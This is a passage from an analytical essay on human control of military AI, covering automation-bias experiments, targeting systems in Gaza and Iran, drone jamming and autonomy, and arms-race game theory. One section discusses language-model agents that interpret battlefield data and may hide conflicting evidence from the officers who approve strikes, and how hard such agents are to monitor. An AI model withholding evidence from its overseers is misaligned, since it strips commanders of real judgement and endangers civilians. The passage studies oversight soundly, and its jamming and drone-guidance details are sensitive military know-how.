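| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets also adjusted their trust in a source according to what they had heard about its testing, while the public hardly did. This is encouraging, but military training may not explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, were better at the task and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

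Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis counted 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Some "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which the AI's advice matched a cadet's correct answer and the cadet had no reason to change it.

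In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia control a simulated gun while watching short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Labels on the screen identified objects correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants shot when they should. In one set of films, participants made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not significantly help. The researchers had warned participants that labels might be wrong, and the sample was small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

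The largest of these experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports that they were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias but urges caution about a single study. The comparison measures willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to catch a bad target. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also suggests that participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching.

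These results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian trainees could see the stranger themselves, and the West Point analysis of wrong advice used only rounds in which cadets could check the answer against a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief image. An officer approving a name or a set of coordinates may be in a similar position to Holbrook's participants, although the Israeli experiment suggests the officer could also become more cautious.

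None of these experiments recreates weeks of work with a system that is usually right. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Their experiment also could not measure errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) measured these errors in a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of important events, while those with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report.

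### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Lavender predicts, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to an investigation carried by the NZ Herald. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

The best-known figures about Lavender come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

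The Israeli military has not confirmed these figures. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* describes procedures for confirming that a target is military and for reducing harm to civilians. It says that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, but it also lists automation bias among the challenges. Such rules are compatible with the officers' account, because a unit can have a sound procedure and still rush it.

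Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence level commanders had accepted. If so, people did exercise judgement, but about what score should put someone on the list. A commander who lowers that score may add thousands of people without considering any of them individually.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, because a man with no connection to a militant group would pass. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the evidence that the target was a militant. Senior leaders may have had little chance to examine that evidence. The NZ Herald reports that their briefings did not indicate whether intelligence came from human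 analysts or machines, and that this omission had long worried several officers.

Shereshevsky is more concerned about the number of targets. The law does not require an army to attack every lawful target, and a shortage of known targets has often limited destruction. If software finds fifty targets a day where analysts found a hundred a year, an army could cause far more destruction even if officers check every target properly. Approval does not prevent this, because officers judge targets one at a time and there may be nobody judging the total.

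### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used another decision-support system, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined data from radar, drones, satellites and intercepted communications, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated attack plans. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

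*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck 13,000 targets within a month with Maven's help. The role of Anthropic's Claude in the roughly 1,000 attacks of the first day is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

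The girls' school that American missiles hit on the first morning was in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation as of late November, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

By their account, the school's site had once belonged to a naval base, and the United States still listed it as military. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that its use had changed, but recorded this in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.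 The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays these details from American media. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, adds staffing cuts to the causes.

If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission. They took the lack of a warning to mean that the software had checked the site, but nobody had set it up to do that.

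Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old data instead. The article points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Both accounts could be true, because people can create a faulty record and then rely too heavily on software that repeats it. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. If so, human approval did not prevent the strike, and ten more minutes with the same file might not have either. But the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times, and satellite images showed a new wall between it and the base. Someone told to look beyond the file could probably have found the mistake.

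There is also little evidence from earlier wars that such software protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. This finding undermines confident claims that AI made the strikes more precise, but it does not prove that the software was to blame, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

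### When a language model interprets the evidence

Language models could take over more of the work that leads up to approval. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model plans a task, uses other software or sensors, examines the results and continues until it judges the task complete. The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that armies cannot combine such agents with real human judgement when they use them to merge battlefield data or manage a battle. (The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

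Her argument concerns agents' ability to decide when to seek more data or consult a person, interpret ambiguous reports, divide a commander's goal into smaller goals, and use memory of earlier events to change their approach. For example, a drone might detect four vehicles while a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. With older software, people must specify in advance how to resolve such conflicts, whereas an agent can interpret them itself. The officer who sees the agent's conclusion may not learn that the reports conflicted.

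Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must form a meaningful part of the explanation of why a target was struck. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer has withheld evidence of an alibi. The police officer's selection of evidence explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly distinguishes classic automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight, from a newer problem, in which the commander may never see them.

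Davidovic also argues that people could not monitor the agents' work in real time without another AI system, which would make interpretations of its own. She does not think human judgement during design and testing is enough either, because an agent can later change its plan in ways that neither its developers nor the commander intended.

The analogy with the prosecutor is persuasive, but it also shows that the problem is older than language models. Commanders have always relied on analysts who decide what to leave out, and in Minab the crucial note was lost between human record-keeping systems. An agent would make the problem worse if nobody could question its choices the way a commander can question an analyst's, or if it discarded too much data for anyone to review.

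Her conclusion that such agents are incompatible with human judgement therefore seems too strong. If a reviewer can open the original images and reports for each proposed strike, and has time to do so, human judgement can still determine which strikes go ahead, even if the reviewer does not follow every step the agent takes. Finding evidence that the agent left out is much harder. A separate team could search for it without using the agent's summary, but this would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

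Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted language-model agents. She found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software and her main example, has one at its core. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, safeguards that a language model does not interpret, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the result.

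### Which remedies have worked?

Training can reduce some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants in a simulated flight task who were taught about automation bias became less likely to follow wrong instructions from the machine, but no better at noticing problems it had not reported. Training of this kind might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but there is less reason to think it would have helped at Minab.

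In the same experiment, two-person crews made both types of error as often as individuals did. A second approval is therefore a weak safeguard if both people look at the same screen. The second reviewer should work from different evidence, such as new satellite images, and preferably without knowing the machine's output or the first reviewer's conclusion.

Making people think before they see or accept the machine's answer has had some success outside the armed forces. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion than when it simply displayed an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so an army that lets its users choose the software may get a less effective design.

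Information about reliability has mixed effects. The West Point cadets gave more weight to a well-tested source, which makes sense if the description is accurate. Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

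The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is indirect. The drone pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment lost awareness as their workload grew, but they were not approving strikes. A cap on workload also achieves little if commanders respond by demanding the same number of approvals from fewer people.

An army could test its reviewers by secretly adding false targets to their lists, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking those targets. Reviewers who miss 10% of false targets would still have about a 4% chance of a perfect score on a test containing 30 of them (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a unit would need to repeat the test regularly with different kinds of error.

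Planted targets also cannot reveal mistakes that the testers share, such as trusting an outdated record. Armies can discover those only by investigating what they hit. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards. He said armed forces rarely ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them.

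## What happens when communications are lost?

Even a reviewer who has good evidence and uses it well must be able to get a decision to the weapon. A drone attacking from a distance needs a link that carries pictures to the operator and commands back. If that link fails, a drone that requires human approval cannot attack, because no approval can reach it. A drone under human supervision attacks anyway, and the operator cannot stop it, unless someone has programmed it to change its behaviour when the link is lost.

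### How links fail

Armies jam a link by broadcasting noise on the frequencies it uses. Russia uses portable jammers to protect the 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment and larger ones to disrupt links over much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of its drone forces.

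A small jammer near a drone can overpower a distant operator's signal because radio signals in open air weaken with the square of distance. If the jammer is 250 metres from the drone, the operator is 10 km away, and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is (10,000 ÷ 250)² = 1,600 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone. Radios that hop between frequencies can tolerate some jamming, but a drone is still most likely to lose contact with its operator near the target, when the operator most needs to see what it is about to hit.

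Terrain and distance can cut the link even without jamming. By the formula used for the ship's radar, an operator with a 4-metre antenna can reach a drone 49 km away if it flies at 100 metres, but only 12 km away once it dives to one metre. Those figures assume flat, empty ground, and hills and buildings block signals at much shorter distances. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

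Some drones have links that withstand jamming better. In a Ukrainian test, the American V-BAT reconnaissance drone kept working while seven powerful jammers operated at once. It later flew 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. But its maker could build only 120 a year at the time, while Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, so most drones will have cheap radios for some time.

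### Which methods keep the human choice of target?

| Method | Who chooses the object to hit | Effect of jamming | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting by radio | Person | Drone crashes or misses | While the link works |
| Remote piloting by optical fibre | Person | None | Yes, unless the fibre breaks |
| Guidance onto a target that a person has locked | Person | Little after the lock | Only if a link survives |
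| Onboard selection | Machine, among types that people have set | None on the selection | Only if the drone has a working link |

A fibre-optic link preserves the most human control under jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, and the operator can watch and steer through the fibre until impact. The drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. But the cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia is testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

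With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks the drone onto it. The onboard computer then steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails. If a jammer cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, the pilot can have the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it has flown out of the jammed area.

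After lock-on, the drone keeps flying at the target a person chose, but more time passes since that choice the further it flies. TFL-1, another Ukrainian module, guides the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which takes 16 to 20 seconds at 25 metres a second. Some systems can lock on from 2 km in good conditions, which takes 80 seconds at that speed. The tracker may also switch to a different object. The standard Molniya follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, without recognising what it is, so it could switch from an army lorry to a bus passing in front.

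A drone can navigate without a pilot and without choosing its own target. Ukraine's long-range drones, for example, can follow a planned route by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. If planners have picked a refinery, the drone only has to find its way there, and the refinery cannot move during the flight.

### How much does onboard guidance help?

If each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1 ÷ *p* drones per hit. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, it needs enough drones (*n*) to make (1 − *p*)ⁿ at most 0.1.

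| Drones and source | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without onboard guidance (CSIS, March 2025) | 10–20% | 5–10 | 11–22 |
| Without it, highly skilled operators (CSIS, March 2025) | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| With onboard guidance (CSIS, March 2025) | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 2 |
| With TFL-1, one brigade's first 20 combat uses (UAS Vision) | About 50% | 2 | 4 |

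The last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. That is too optimistic for drones without guidance, because a jammer that stops the first may well stop the next ten.

CSIS took its success rates from interviews, including with companies that sell these systems, although people from several military organisations agreed with the figures. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", not necessarily on a tank's weakest point. CSIS says in its summary that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, but its figures imply 3.5 to 8 times.

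The combat result in UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* is less encouraging than TFL-1's ten early trials, all of which hit the target. A module that succeeds three times in four would have about a 6% chance of matching that record. Even at a 50% hit rate, though, the module is well worth its price. The Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest attack drones at $400. At a 15% hit rate, each hit costs about $2,700. Adding a $100 module that raises the rate to 50% reduces the cost per hit to $1,000.

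These gains come from drones whose operators had already chosen the target. They are good evidence that an army can keep most of its hits under jamming while operators still choose the targets. They do not measure what an army would gain by letting drones choose, which would matter mainly when the operator loses the link before finding a target.

### Which drones choose their own targets?

In March 2025 CSIS found that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. By April 2026 it had concluded, in a study of Russian drones, that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous one, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for mobile networks. Those from October and November had no modems, but they carried a computer that could recognise objects in images.

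The same study reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator might have intervened, which weakens this as evidence of autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but that the V2U comes closest. The two assessments are compatible if "end-to-end" means every stage of a mission, since a drone can do much less than that and still count as an autonomous weapon.

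In 2026 Russia put similar technology into the Molniya. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser and radio expert, said on 3 July that Russia had begun using the autonomous version "en masse" around the city of Zaporizhzhia, but he did not say how many (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). He said that, with no control channel, these drones navigate by camera, find the target they need and can attack it (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Russia also used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

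The evidence about Ukraine's own drones is patchier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers two years earlier, after being sent towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy everything they encountered. Ukraine has not confirmed this. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the guidance modules its brigades buy.

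Other reports suggest that Ukraine is at least moving in the same direction. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its target independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that does this in Crimea. It is therefore fairly well established that both countries have tried such weapons, but not how often they use them or how often the weapons choose the wrong target. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

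### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In August the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describe the newspaper's evidence. By their accounts, Russian operators had directed the drone to that station, where its computer would pick the final target, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

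There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. This does not prove that they chose targets, since a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The report's evidence that they chose targets is an unencrypted computer from the attack, which Ukrainian experts said held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the system had been trained to attack.

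Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but the photographs do not show what its software did. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The technical findings also come from one side in the war. Publishing the code, or letting an independent laboratory examine it, would make the case much stronger.

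Even if the report is entirely correct, the machine's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. People chose the petrol station, and the drone hit a building before it reached a tank. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, but would presumably still have attacked the station. It is also debatable whether a person or the machine selected the target, because that depends on whether the target was the station or a tank. A rule that requires people to choose targets therefore has to specify how precisely they must choose.

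Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April, but did not specify whether anyone had died.

### What should a weapon do without a link?

Designers and commanders can decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. They have five main options.

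| Behaviour | Military cost | Risk to civilians | Compatible with a control requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Shorter reach; the target may escape | Low if the weapon disarms first | Yes |
| Wait | Uses fuel, exposes the weapon to fire and may lose the target | Low while it holds fire | Yes, if a person decides afresh afterwards |
| Disable itself | Loses the weapon | Falling wreckage and unexploded munitions | Yes |
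| Finish an approved attack | Small | Nobody can stop it if civilians arrive | Yes, within a short time limit |
| Search for new targets | Smallest, though it may hit decoys or friendly forces | Highest | Only if the rule accepts tight prior limits in place of approval and supervision |

Returning seems safest, but a drone with enough fuel for 20 km can attack only within 10 km if it must always be able to come back. It may also have to find its way home while the enemy jams satellite navigation. Waiting works better if the drone first climbs or backs away from the jammer, because it would not regain contact by circling inside the jammed area. With either option, an enemy can protect a rocket launcher by putting a cheap jammer beside it.

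A weapon that disables itself can still hurt people. Some of the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. One that Ukraine shot down had a separate circuit to detonate it if someone opened the cover. A control rule should therefore require the weapon to make its explosives safe, and preferably to come down away from houses.

For most short-range drones that lose their link, finishing an approved attack is the best compromise. The danger depends on where the drone is flying and how long it flies after people lose the ability to stop it. If civilians pass a spot at random once every two hours on average, the chance that one arrives during a 20-second approach is about 0.3%. On a street where someone passes once a minute on average, it is 28%, and during an 80-second approach it is 74%. The time limit for finishing an attack without a link should therefore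 be much shorter in a town, or the drone should attack there only while the link works. The drone should also break off if its tracker loses the target. Under those conditions, losing the link during the final approach is much like reaching the point in any missile's flight after which no one can stop it. The HALO Act restricts drones that lose contact, but it would allow such an attack because an operator has already selected the target.

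A weapon that searches for new targets after losing its communications link cannot satisfy a rule that requires approval of each target or a supervisor who can intervene. It could satisfy a rule that accepts limits set in advance, but only if a commander would have been willing to launch it without a link in the first place. Otherwise, the enemy could remove human supervision by jamming the link.

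All five options also need a definition of a lost link, since weak signals come and go. If the threshold is half a second without a signal, drones will abandon attacks at every brief interruption. If it is ten seconds, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 250 metres before it responds, which is about the radius a portable jammer protects. An army that sets the threshold that long has in effect chosen to let the drone finish its attack, whichever option it has selected.

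## What if an adversary does not comply?

An army that makes its drones hold fire when they lose contact gives the enemy a reason to jam them. If the enemy's own drones keep searching and choose what to hit, commanders will ask why they should accept a restriction that only they follow. Part of the answer is legal. The rest depends on how much the restriction weakens the army in combat, and on whether anyone can tell if the other side is following it.

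### Does an enemy's violation end the duty to obey?

One side's violations do not release the other from most of its duties under IHL. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out 161 rules that an ICRC study identified as customary law, and under Rule 140 the duty to respect IHL does not depend on reciprocity. Additional Protocol I adds that an army still has its duties towards civilians when its enemy breaks the law. For example, if one side's drones hit buses, the other side must still distinguish buses from army lorries.

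The law makes a narrow exception for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. A government may use them only when other measures have failed, must keep them proportionate, and must end them once the enemy complies. It may never use them against prisoners or the wounded, and customary law gives the parties to a civil war no right to reprisals.

A new treaty rule on human approval would probably be easier to escape. Many governments want to add one to the CCW as a new protocol. Under Article 7 of the CCW, when a non-member joins the fighting, a protocol's members remain bound towards one another, but they have to apply the protocol towards the non-member only if it accepts and applies the protocol too. If Russia stayed out of the protocol, a member at war with Russia could therefore drop human approval without breaching it, unless the drafters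 wrote a stricter clause.

The general law of treaties also lets a state that is specially affected by another country's serious breach suspend the treaty towards that country. It cannot suspend provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, but lawyers could argue over whether an approval rule protects people or limits arms. States can also withdraw from a treaty, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did from the one banning anti-personnel mines over the winter of 2025–26. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined that treaty.

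National policy is the easiest kind of commitment to abandon. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were "more willing to delegate authority to machines" (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*).

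### Does keeping human approval mean losing?

Fear of losing a strategic advantage may stop governments from regulating their own forces unilaterally, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). A simple model helps show when that fear is justified.

Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval for some class of weapons. If both keep it, each gets 0. A country that removes it alone gains a military advantage *g* but pays *a*, the cost of the accidents that approval would have prevented, while its opponent loses *l*. If both remove it, their advantages cancel out and each gets −*a*. With *g* = *l* = 3, country A's results are:

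| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents cost 1** | | |
| A keeps approval | 0 | −3 |
| A removes approval | 2 | −1 |
| **Accidents cost 4** | | |
| A keeps approval | 0 | −3 |
| A removes approval | −1 | −4 |

When accidents lower a country's payoff by 1, A does better by removing approval whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both remove it and end up with −1, although both would get 0 if they both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When accidents lower the payoff by 4, A does better by keeping approval whatever B does, so a country gains nothing by removing it because its opponent has.

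These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *g*, *l* or *a* for a real weapon. But the algebra shows when "they will do it, so we must" could be a sound argument. Removing approval changes A's result by *g* − *a* if B keeps approval and by *l* − *a* if B removes it. When *g* and *l* are equal, these changes are the same, so B's choice affects A's result but not whether A should remove approval. B's behaviour gives A a reason to remove approval only if the loss from accidents (*a*) is larger than the gain from getting ahead (*g*) but smaller than the loss from falling behind (*l*).

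Suppose *g* = 2, *l* = 5 and *a* = 3. Country A should then keep approval if B keeps it and remove it if B removes it. If A thinks B has secretly removed approval with probability *p*, keeping its own gives A −5*p* on average, and removing it gives 2(1 − *p*) − 3, or −1 − 2*p*. Keeping approval is better if *p* is below one third, so A doesn't need proof that B is complying, only enough evidence to think cheating is fairly unlikely.

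Cooperation can also survive in the prisoner's dilemma if the two countries expect to face each other for years. Suppose both keep approval until one discovers the other cheating, then both remove it for good. If accidents lower a country's payoff by 1, a country that cheats gets 2 a year until discovery and −1 a year afterwards. If the rivalry has a probability *d* of lasting from each year to the next, and discovery takes *k* years, a country does worse by cheating when *d*ᵏ is above two thirds. The rivalry must have at least a 67% chance of continuing each year if discovery takes one year, and 87% if it takes three. This reasoning applies better to peacetime rivals than to countries already at war, because a short war could end before anyone discovers the cheating.

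The model also leaves out people who have no say in the decision. Civilian deaths count towards *a* only as much as the government that causes them cares about them, so the choice with the best result for a country may still be wrong or illegal.

### When does approval slow an army down?

*g* depends partly on approval's share of the total time an attack takes. Suppose an army needs 20 minutes to find a rocket launcher, one minute to approve the attack and nine minutes to fly a drone there. Removing approval cuts the total from 30 minutes to 29, or by about 3%. But if two groups of armed drones meet in the air, and each needs one second to detect the other, four to get approval and one to fire, removing approval cuts the total from six seconds to two, or by two-thirds.

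Altmann (2024) observes in *Verification Is Possible* that human reaction times make little difference in a very unequal fight. Against an equal opponent, however, an army can lose the target or the weapon itself because of seconds of radio delay and minutes of thought.

An army can gain some of the advantages attributed to autonomy and still require a person to approve attacks. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* mentions operating without a communications link, making up for shortages of frontline troops, and being cheap enough to lose. A remotely piloted drone can be just as cheap. Software that flies drones can reduce the number of pilots needed while one person still approves the attacks. Only operating without a link conflicts directly with approval, mainly when the drone loses its link before anyone has chosen a target.

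Even fast defences could allow more human control than they do now. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would exempt weapons that protect people against missiles and shells, but would let them fire without a human decision only when waiting longer for one would be unsafe.

An army doesn't have to answer an autonomous weapon with one of the same kind. If the enemy sends drones that choose their own targets in a town, the defenders need guns, interceptors, nets and shelters. Letting their own drones attack lorries without human approval would not stop the incoming drones, although it might help them destroy launch sites faster.

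### Arms races and accidental escalation

If both countries in the model stop requiring human approval, each suffers only the harm from its own accidents. Critics of autonomous weapons think the real harm would be greater, because the countries' weapons would react to each other.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, expect an arms race because autonomous weapons, which need no uranium or centrifuges, are easier to copy than nuclear ones. Anyone who already has a remote-controlled drone could make it fire at whatever matches a simple pattern, and rivals can copy or steal the software. Altmann put the number of countries with armed drones at around 40 in 2024.

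In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but shares much of the worry behind it. He uses a definition under which rivals in an arms race increase military spending by more than 10% a year, when 4 to 5% is normal. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. That figure is old, and AI spending was hard to count even then. He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer makes others less safe. Each country automates to keep up with the others, and all may end up with faster wars that they control less.

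Scharre also fears that countries will hurry weapons into service before testing them properly. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from schedules and a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. An army may therefore skip tests even when no foreign rival is close to catching up.

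Escalation can be accidental, when it starts with something nobody intended, or inadvertent, when one side's deliberate act provokes the other more than the first side expected. Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms from two countries facing each other at close range during a crisis. One swarm fires because its software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket launch, and the other fires back before any person understands what has happened. Nobody can test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because neither country will share its software with the other. They point out that during the Cold War, people had minutes or hours to discover that warnings of a nuclear attack were false.

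Two programs can also produce an absurd result when each follows a simple rule. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other program set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, which takes a $100 book to $23.7 million in 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and a seller eventually intervened. Stock exchanges use automatic "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can impose a pause on two armies.

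Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is less convinced that AI will make war more likely. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons, he argues that many of the warnings assume states will act against their own interests. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. He expects countries to take more risks with AI if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

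This is a good reason to doubt that governments will automate everything they can, but it is less reassuring about errors they don't foresee. The American army also wanted its Patriot batteries to work, but they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Horowitz himself warns that people tend to overestimate a technology when it is new and they have little experience of its failures.

The experimental evidence is limited. In a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, which a rival might mistake for preparation to attack. But the exercise was exploratory, and a wargame's results depend on how its designers expect the machines to behave. It supports the claim that such escalation is possible, but cannot establish how likely it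 is.

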